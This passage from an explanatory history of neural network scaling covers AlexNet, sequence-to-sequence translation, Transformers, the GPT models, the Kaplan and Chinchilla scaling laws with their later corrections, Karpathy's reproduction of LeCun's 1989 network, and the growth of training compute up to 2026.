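| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky put half of the feature maps on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers.

The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%. Two of the seven had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%. A single AlexNet trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won.

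LeCun's group already had most of the design by 1998. LeNet-5 also read pixels, alternated convolution with subsampling, ended in fully connected layers and learned by backpropagation, and the group had enlarged its training set with shifted copies. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered the rectified linear unit their most important change. It outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive total, so derivatives don't shrink at every layer as they do with an S-shaped curve. A small test network with these units reached the same training error in a sixth of the steps it needed with S-shaped ones.

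AlexNet also needed protection against overfitting. It had 60 million parameters, but the 1.2 million training labels held only about 12 million bits of information, since choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained it on random patches of each image and their mirror images, and altered the colours. They also used dropout, a new method from Hinton's group that switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. They reported substantial overfitting when they left out either the patches or dropout.

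They tested some of their other changes separately. Splitting the network over two cards, which allowed more feature maps, cut the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller network on one card. Making strongly active units dampen their neighbours also cut it by 1.2 points, and letting the subsampled blocks overlap cut it by 0.3. These effects are small compared with the gap of nearly 9 points between a single AlexNet and the best earlier method on the 2010 contest's test images. The results fit the view that scale accounted for most of the improvement, but the paper includes no experiment with a network as small as LeNet-5 trained on ImageNet, or with AlexNet trained on far fewer images.

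The number of parameters is also a poor measure of what made AlexNet accurate. Its three fully connected layers hold about 96% of the parameters, but removing any of the middle convolutional layers, which hold about 1% each, raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about 2 percentage points.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the paper that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They also argued that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so the network needed built-in knowledge of images to make up for the missing data. In a new introduction in 2017, they put more weight on learning. They wrote that, with enough computation and data, "learning beats programming" on complicated tasks with noisy evidence, and they called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". They also recalled that a leading computer vision conference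 had once rejected a paper by LeCun's group because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### Translation with two recurrent networks

AlexNet's input and output have fixed sizes, whereas a sentence and its translation can each have any length. Sutskever moved to Google and worked on this problem with two colleagues there. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and apply the same weights at every step. In the simplest kind, the state after word t is

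hₜ = σ(W xₜ + V hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the list of numbers for the word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, W and V are tables of weights and σ is an S-shaped curve. Over a long sentence the derivatives shrink at each step. Sutskever and colleagues therefore used long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that adds to its memory instead of rewriting it each time, which lets derivatives survive over many steps.

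One LSTM reads the English sentence and ends with a state v of 8,000 numbers. A second starts from that state and produces the French sentence word by word. The probability of a whole translation y₁, …, yₙ is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | v) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training increases the logarithm of this probability for human translations. The network's vocabulary includes an end marker, and a translation ends when the network produces it.

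Each LSTM had four layers, and together they had 384 million parameters, over six times as many as AlexNet. Most of these were in tables that held 1,000 numbers for each word, for a vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. Only 64 million were in the recurrent layers. The training set had 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones. Training made seven and a half passes over this data and took about ten days on eight graphics cards. At six operations per weight used, training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, four or five times AlexNet's total.

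BLEU, the standard score for translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one made by a person.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM pair, English in normal order | 26.2 |
| One LSTM pair, English reversed | 30.6 |
| Conventional phrase-based system | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM pairs averaged, English reversed | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based system with the LSTMs choosing among its candidates | 36.5 |
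| Best system in the 2014 competition | 37.0 |

A single network translated less well than the conventional system, while an average of five did better than that system but not as well as the best competitor. Feeding in the English words in reverse order improved the translations more than averaging five networks did. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation, but they thought reversal made it easier for gradient descent to get started by putting the first English words next to the first French ones, even though the average distance between matching words stayed the same. Each extra layer also cut the perplexity by nearly 10%.

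### "Success is guaranteed"

Sutskever drew a much broader conclusion than these scores required. The translation paper argues in its introduction that if a large, deep network can perform well with some setting of its parameters, and the labelled data contain enough information, backpropagation "will find these parameters and solve the problem". When he presented the work in December 2014, he went further, stating on his concluding slide that a very big dataset and a very big neural network guarantee success.

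He had come to this view as a doctoral student. In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), he said an earlier project on training deep networks had convinced him that anyone who trains a very large one on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He allowed in the same interview that a network given a problem "might not solve it perfectly". In December 2024 the NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) gave the translation paper an award for lasting influence, and Sutskever showed his old slides in his talk. He suggested that a charitable listener could say their conclusion had come true, but predicted that pretraining would end.

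Sutskever gave the conditions most fully in January 2015, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. They were a network powerful enough to represent a solution, a fast computer, a large and representative set of examples with fairly clean labels, and carefully chosen starting weights. In *Success is the only possible outcome*, a set of course slides based on Sutskever's, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) list a large enough network, labelled training set and budget for graphics cards.

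Sutskever based his argument that a solution exists on how fast people recognize things. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 100 times a second, and people recognize a face in about a tenth of a second, so the process can involve at most about ten neurons firing in sequence. He concluded that a large network with ten layers should be able to do the same. He granted that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, which would break the argument. The argument also doesn't cover translation, his own best example, because nobody translates a long sentence in a tenth of a second.

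He calculated how much data would be enough to limit overfitting. A network with N parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2³²ᴺ forms, and a theorem of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant implies that it cannot overfit much once it has more than about 32N training examples. If only four bits of each parameter matter, 4N is enough. Even by the lower figure, AlexNet would have needed 240 million images, but it had 1.2 million. The translation network would have needed 1.5 billion examples, but it had 348 million French words to predict, even if each counts as a separate example. Because his own networks succeeded with far less data than the rule requires, it can't be used to work out the minimum needed for success.

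The starting weights matter because each layer multiplies the signal by its weights. If the weights are so small that each layer halves the signal, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and changes in the input hardly affect the output. In a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever blamed starting weights that were too small for the old belief that deep networks could not learn. He also said there are "no mathematical guarantees whatsoever" that training will succeed.

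Sutskever had found that backpropagation could fail on parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a row of bits is odd. Minsky and Papert had used the same task against the perceptron. His networks learned parity for 25 and 29 bits but never for 31, though he didn't say that 31 bits was impossible. A suitable network exists, with one hidden unit for each possible count of 1s, and a program can produce billions of correctly labelled examples. The translation paper's claim that backpropagation will find the parameters, taken literally, therefore failed in his own experiment. His explanation was that networks first learn simple correlations and build on them, but parity has none, because knowing any single bit leaves the answer at fifty-fifty.

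Sutskever's "guaranteed" was too strong. He gave no figure for "large enough", so any failure can be blamed on a network or dataset that was too small, and he admitted that nobody can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem. His claim was still bold and largely right as a forecast about tasks that people do quickly and that have simple patterns to start from. Few researchers had been willing to make such a claim before cheap graphics cards and ImageNet made it possible to test.

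The recipe then required labelled data, which made it narrower than today's. Sutskever called learning from unlabelled data "mysterious" and told Beyer in August 2015 that it had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. But the second half of his translation network was already a language model, a kind of network that Bengio's group had trained without labels.

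## Transformers and scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

Sutskever's 2014 translation network had to process the words of a sentence one after another, which wasted much of the power of graphics chips. Programmers could train on many sentences at once, but long sentences soon filled the memory. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, mostly at Google, described the Transformer, a network that processes every word of a passage at the same time. Earlier translation networks had combined recurrence with a technique called attention, and the Transformer used attention without recurrence.

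### How attention works

A Transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, as Bengio's 2003 language model did with words. In every layer, attention then mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. The layer multiplies each list by three tables of trained weights to get three shorter lists, called the token's query, key and value. It compares a token's query with keys to determine which tokens matter at that position, and the values hold the information those tokens contribute.

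Suppose a model has read "Dog chases its" and is working on the last word, whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1). For each key, it multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds the products. It divides each total by 2, the square root of how many numbers a key contains. It then takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives weights that add to 1.

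| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (5, 2) |
| chases | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 0) |
| its | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 3) |

The output for "its" is the weighted sum of the values, (4.26, 2.03), which is close to the value for "Dog". The layer does the same for every token, so with all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

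Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the step with the exponentials. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers. If those numbers behave like independent random ones with a variance of 1, the totals have a standard deviation of 8. Exponentials of numbers that large would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the derivatives would almost vanish. Dividing by √64 prevents this.

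Each layer ran eight of these calculations in parallel, each with its own tables of weights, and joined the results. A small network with 2,048 hidden units then processed each position separately, using the same weights for every position. Since a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the model also added a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position.

### Why it trains faster

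A recurrent layer needs as many steps as there are tokens, because each state depends on the one before. An attention layer needs a fixed number of steps however long the passage is. During training the whole text is already available, so the chip can compute every query, key and value together. To stop a token from using the words it is supposed to predict, the program sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. One pass through a passage therefore yields a prediction at every position. (When the model writes new text, it still has to produce one token at a time.)

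Attention also carries information between two distant words in a single step, rather than through every word in between, which makes relations between them easier to learn. However, it must compare each token with every other. For a passage of n tokens and layers d numbers wide, attention takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². At a width of 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for 50 tokens, and about ten times as many for 5,000.

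Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics cards. It scored 28.4 on the BLEU scale for English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier result, which had come from several networks combined. A smaller version trained in 12 hours, using roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and scored 38.1 on English to French. Sutskever's network, a single pair of LSTMs, had used 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and scored 30.6. This is a large improvement for similar amounts of compute, although some of it comes from data, because the Transformer had three times as many sentence pairs to learn from.

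### Text without labels

Sutskever's translation network and AlexNet had learned from sentences and pictures that people had translated or labelled, whereas a language model can learn from any text by predicting the next token. Bengio's group had already trained a network this way in 2003, but researchers now discovered how much such a model could be used for. The first of OpenAI's GPT models removed only part of the need for labels. According to *GPT* (2018), a set of notes on the model, the company trained it on unlabelled books and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labelled examples of each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues explained in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) why needing these labelled examples was still a serious limit. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and people had to collect new ones for every task. A large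 model tuned on a narrow set of examples could also pick up accidental patterns in them and do worse on the real task than its test score suggested.

The next two models dealt with these problems by putting the task into the text itself.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | What it newly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | About 100 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books | Used one pretrained Transformer for many tasks, with fine-tuning for each |
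| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes of web pages | Attempted tasks without any fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia | Picked up tasks from a few examples in its input |

The figure of 40 gigabytes is from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarizes a discussion of GPT-3. OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2's training data by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits GPT-2 with showing that one language model might handle several tasks with its parameters unchanged. But GPT-2's results were often poor. It correctly answered 4% of one set of factual questions, and GPT-3 later correctly answered 29.9%.

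To give GPT-3 a task, a user wrote a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continued the text. In one test, models had to supply the missing last word of a passage. The passage alone does not indicate that the answer must be exactly one word, so a model may predict some other sensible continuation. GPT-3 got 86.4% right after several examples with a blank and an answer, compared with 76.2% without them and 68% for the best earlier system. The examples did not change its parameters. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning a new task from the examples or recognizing one from its training.

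GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems on one set of trivia questions and lost to them on others, and it did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had left some of the test material in its training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the overlap made little difference to most scores.

For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes and repeated the sources it considered better. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text. The network's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, some 600,000 times AlexNet's.

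### Baidu's learning curves

OpenAI had a reason to expect that such an expensive model would work. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, had measured how error falls as training sets grow, much as the Bell Labs group did for digits in 1993. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they used about 50 years of graphics-chip time on four kinds of task, looking for the best network size for each amount of data. In every case the error was close to a power law, proportional to 1/m^β for m training examples. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent β.

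| Task | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | About 225 times |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |

For the last two rows, the error is the language model's loss. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so error on real tasks fell far more slowly than expected. A better architecture or training method lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent architectures had almost exactly the same exponent for predicting words.

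Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to hold only in the middle of the range of dataset sizes. With too little data, a network does no better than guessing, which happened on ImageNet below about 25 images per category. With very large datasets, mislabelled and ambiguous examples leave some error that more data cannot remove.

### Kaplan's laws and the case for big models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for Transformers in January 2020, varying the number of parameters and the training compute as well as the data. With N parameters, D tokens or C units of compute as the only limit, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss L as

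L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while the loss changed by a few percent.

Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, with a fixed amount of compute, it is best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times as large and use only twice as much data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Hestness and colleagues had found that data should grow faster than the model, but they had looked for the best model size for a given dataset, with no fixed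 limit on compute.

The 2020 laws could not hold forever, since a loss that follows a pure power law eventually approaches zero and text is never perfectly predictable. They also contradicted one another. If data grows as slowly as it does under the compute law, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the minimum that the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this would happen at around 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, and its loss was only slightly off the predicted line.

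OpenAI followed the advice to favour size when it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and other companies went further. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that all of these models were too large for the compute used to train them. The DeepMind group trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training data. One method used nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. Loss was lowest at an intermediate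 size, and that size rose steadily with the budget. All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

One of the methods fitted a formula to the results of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor of this text would still have. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected errors in the fit.

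| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Take Gopher's budget, which DeepMind put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Because C ≈ 6ND, the product of parameters and tokens is fixed at 9.6 × 10²². Making the model 1% larger means using 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the parameter term by α percent, and the second raises the data term by β percent. At the best split these effects cancel:

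αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D by C/6N and solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the first factor is 0.12 and the exponent on the second is 0.513. The best model has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. The table compares this with two other ways to use the same compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
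|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.991 |

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even these small differences take a lot of compute to close. By the same formula, a model with the best split could match the loss of the 280-billion-parameter model using just over half the compute.

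DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute as Gopher. On an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% of questions right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different mix of data. In a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, though, a model of the size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended outperformed one sized according to Kaplan's law.

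Developers remember the result as a rule for allocating compute: about 20 tokens per parameter. It resembles the 1980s rule of ten examples per weight, but that rule was meant to prevent overfitting. Hoffmann's models had little chance to overfit because they saw most of their text only once.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Kaplan's group estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann's group put the exponent at about 0.50. Hoffmann's group attributed the difference to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan's group had scheduled this decline over 130 billion tokens in every run, so a model evaluated after far fewer tokens had not benefited from the full decline, which made short training look worse than it was.

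Two studies in 2024 found that this explanation accounts for little of the gap. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduced Kaplan's approach, then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. The figures are for one of the paper's two datasets.

| Change, added to those above | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 |
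| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with no decline | 0.52 |

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra tokens to finish it, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The starting exponent is 0.86 instead of 0.73 because the 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size. Kaplan's group got 0.88 before that adjustment.

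Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to Kaplan's group not counting the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers. In a model with two layers of width 128, the table has 6.4 million parameters and the layers have 0.4 million. In the largest models, the table adds about 5% to the parameter count.

Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count makes the exponent appear to be ¾ for very small models of a fixed shape. Nearly all their parameters are in the table, which grows in proportion to the width, while the counted parameters, those outside the table, grow as width³. If total parameters and data should grow equally, data also grows in proportion to the width. Counted compute, which is proportional to counted parameters times data, then grows as width⁴, so counted parameters grow as counted compute to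 the power ¾. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Chinchilla's formula, analysed them with Kaplan's method over Kaplan's range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the table.

The two studies weigh the causes of the disagreement differently, but both support Hoffmann's advice and reject his group's explanation. Kaplan's law described small models reasonably well, but companies then applied it to models a hundred times larger, where the omitted table no longer mattered.

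### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The formula in Hoffmann's paper had problems too. With its original constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has 40 billion parameters and is trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. That is about 60 tokens per parameter, three times Chinchilla's ratio. Chinchilla's size agreed better with the paper's other two methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They found that Hoffmann's group had averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors on Hoffmann's paper confirmed the mistake. That paper had also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

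The same mistake made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. In June 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* confirmed the correction from the published graph, finding a range about 0.045 wide and centred near 0.50. The corrected result still supports the advice to increase parameters and data together.

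The estimate of E is less reliable. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, a change nearly as large as the 0.16 gap between E and the loss of the best model in the worked example. A developer could not use the fit to tell how much further the loss could fall.

### How well the fits hold now

The Chinchilla formula is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). To fit it, a program starts from 4,500 different guesses at the five constants, improves each one and keeps the best. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss across a large grid of training runs. But when it was fitted to only a sparse selection of those runs, its errors on the most distant predictions were about six times those of a newer formula. When both were fitted to the full grid, they were almost equally accurate at that distance.

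The choice of runs matters because if every model in a study gets 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and researchers cannot tell from the data which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a single ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Chinchilla's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50.

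Developers now often ignore the 20-to-1 rule on purpose. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the worked example, the 20-billion-parameter model has a loss only 0.017 above the best one and costs less than a third as much per token to run, so a company with many users may well prefer it.

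Nobody has a settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason unclear. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, work through one possible mechanism, in which text contains a few common patterns and many rare ones. If the r-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/r², and not knowing it adds an amount proportional to 1/r^1.2 to the loss, then a hundred times more text reveals ten times as many patterns, and the loss from the remaining ones falls by 37%. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.1, close to Kaplan's 0.095 for data. The model assumes that seeing a pattern once is enough to learn it, and choosing other frequencies can produce almost any exponent. Zhao and Ren also warn that an exponent describes one family of models over the range that researchers measured, and that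 forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond that range.

### Loss and particular abilities

Each of these formulas predicts a single number, the average loss on text like the training data. Developers can use the prediction to choose a model's size before paying for the training run, and to notice when something has gone wrong during it. Kaplan and colleagues already cautioned that a smooth fall in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in ability.

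OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, and their loss fell smoothly with size. On a missing-word test, adding examples to the input lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by about 10%. No one could have predicted this reversal from the losses alone.

Average scores are easier to predict than individual ones. GPT-3's average over 42 tests rose fairly steadily with model size. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 exam subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also found almost no difference in how much toxic language the two models produced unprompted, even though Chinchilla predicted text better.

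## What the 1989 network shares with a language model

GPT-3 differs from LeCun's digit readers in so many ways that comparing them directly does not show which differences mattered. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy separated some of these differences by rebuilding the 9,760-parameter 1989 network, then adding later methods and more data in stages while keeping the network the same size.

### Karpathy's reproduction

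Karpathy believed that the original postal digits no longer existed, so he made a substitute from MNIST, the public collection of 70,000 digits on which LeCun's group had trained and tested LeNet-5. He shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16, then drew 7,291 at random for training and 2,007 for testing, as in 1989. He had to guess which feature maps feed which units in the second layer, because the 1989 paper doesn't include that detail. He also had to guess how to set the starting weights, because the paper's formula seemed to be missing a square root. He used plain gradient descent in place of the original method, which also estimates curvature.

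Andrej Karpathy's 2022 reproduction of the network misread 4.09% of the test digits, while the original misread 5.0%. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days on a workstation. A powerful graphics chip was slower than the laptop because the network is tiny and learned from one digit at a time, which left the chip little to do in parallel.

He then brought the training up to date.

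| Change, added to those above | Passes | Training error | Test error | Test mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of 1989 | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0% | 4.38% | 87 |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 0% | 3.59% | 72 |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% | 32 |

The first change replaced the squared error with the loss that language models use. The second introduced AdamW, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each parameter based on its recent derivatives and pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The third shifted each training image by up to one pixel in each direction. The last change added two of AlexNet's features.

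Together these methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the network larger or slower to use. Training took longer, and Karpathy estimated that it would have run for almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation.

With the old methods, increasing the training set from 7,291 digits to 50,000, about seven times as many, reduced the error from 4.09% to 2.74%. With both the extra data and the new methods, the error was 1.25%, or 24 mistakes. If more data kept reducing the error at the same rate, the old methods would need about 90 times the original data to match the new methods' error on the original data. This is a rough estimate because two measurements cannot show whether the rate would hold.

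Karpathy concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989 without slowing down its reading of digits. But training would have taken the workstation about three months, because a hundred passes through 50,000 digits is 5 million presentations, 30 times the original number.

He also built a very small vision transformer, which takes pieces of an image in place of words. It had roughly as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but he could not get it to perform as well. A convolutional network has some knowledge of images built in, whereas a Transformer has to learn most of it from examples, and the training set had only 7,291 digits.

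### Easier digits and one order of changes

The original digits may have survived. Stanford hosts a public set of 7,291 training and 2,007 test images and thanks LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T for it. The encyclopedia article *MNIST database* says the 1989 network used the postal set with these numbers. The public images may have been processed further, because Florida State University's description of the data says the digits were straightened to remove their slant, a step the 1989 paper doesn't mention.

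The substitution matters because the postal digits are harder to read. Two people misread about 2.5% of the postal test set, and Stanford calls that error rate excellent for a program. Karpathy's improved network misread only 1.59% of his test digits, so his digits were almost certainly easier. LeCun's group had blamed most of its mistakes on badly cut or mislabelled digits. Newer methods such as dropout can't restore a missing piece of a digit, so they would probably have removed less than 60% of the mistakes on the original data. Someone could check this by running Karpathy's program on the public postal set.

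Some of the steps in the table are also too small to interpret. Chance alone would typically move a count of 80 mistakes by about nine, so neither the new loss nor the new optimizer has a clear effect by itself. Karpathy reported one result for each step, and only training and test errors, so he may have chosen changes partly because they suited these particular 2,007 test digits.

The effect of each change also depends on the changes made before it. Adding shifted images removed 29 mistakes from a network that already fitted its training digits perfectly, but it might have removed more or fewer from the original version. Karpathy did not try the changes in other orders. He did find that training the original network for longer did not help much, and neither did switching it to rectified linear units, so he credited most of the last improvement to dropout.

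Finally, because the network was small, Karpathy's experiment leaves out some of the methods that made language models possible. He pointed out that several later inventions, such as normalizing the numbers that pass between layers, matter mainly in much larger models.

### From 10¹⁰ to 10²⁶ operations

The 9,760-parameter network performs about 64,000 multiply-adds on each digit. At the usual six training operations for each of these, training took about

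64,000 × 6 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Today's largest training runs use thousands of trillions of times as much computation as training the 1989 network did. This comparison uses the research institute Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 1989 |
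|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 9,760-parameter network | 1989 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 40 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8,000 trillion |

The computation used for training grew by a factor of about two a year from 1989 to 2012, and about five a year from 2012 to 2025. The growth had different causes in the two periods. LeCun's workstation did about 250,000 useful operations a second, while each of the two graphics cards Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet did about 500 billion. AlexNet trained for twice as long as the 1989 network, so nearly all the increase up to 2012 came from faster chips.

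Since then, developers have increased computing power mostly by buying more chips. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that an AI company could train one model on 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of their peak rate, for an estimated total of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That run would use 100,000 times as many chips as Krizhevsky's, for about 16 times as long, and each chip would do some 1,500 times as many operations a second as one of his cards, though on less precise numbers.

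That estimate put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate such figures. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

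OpenAI has also stopped increasing compute as steeply as it once did. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes how each new GPT model used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern, but it used less.

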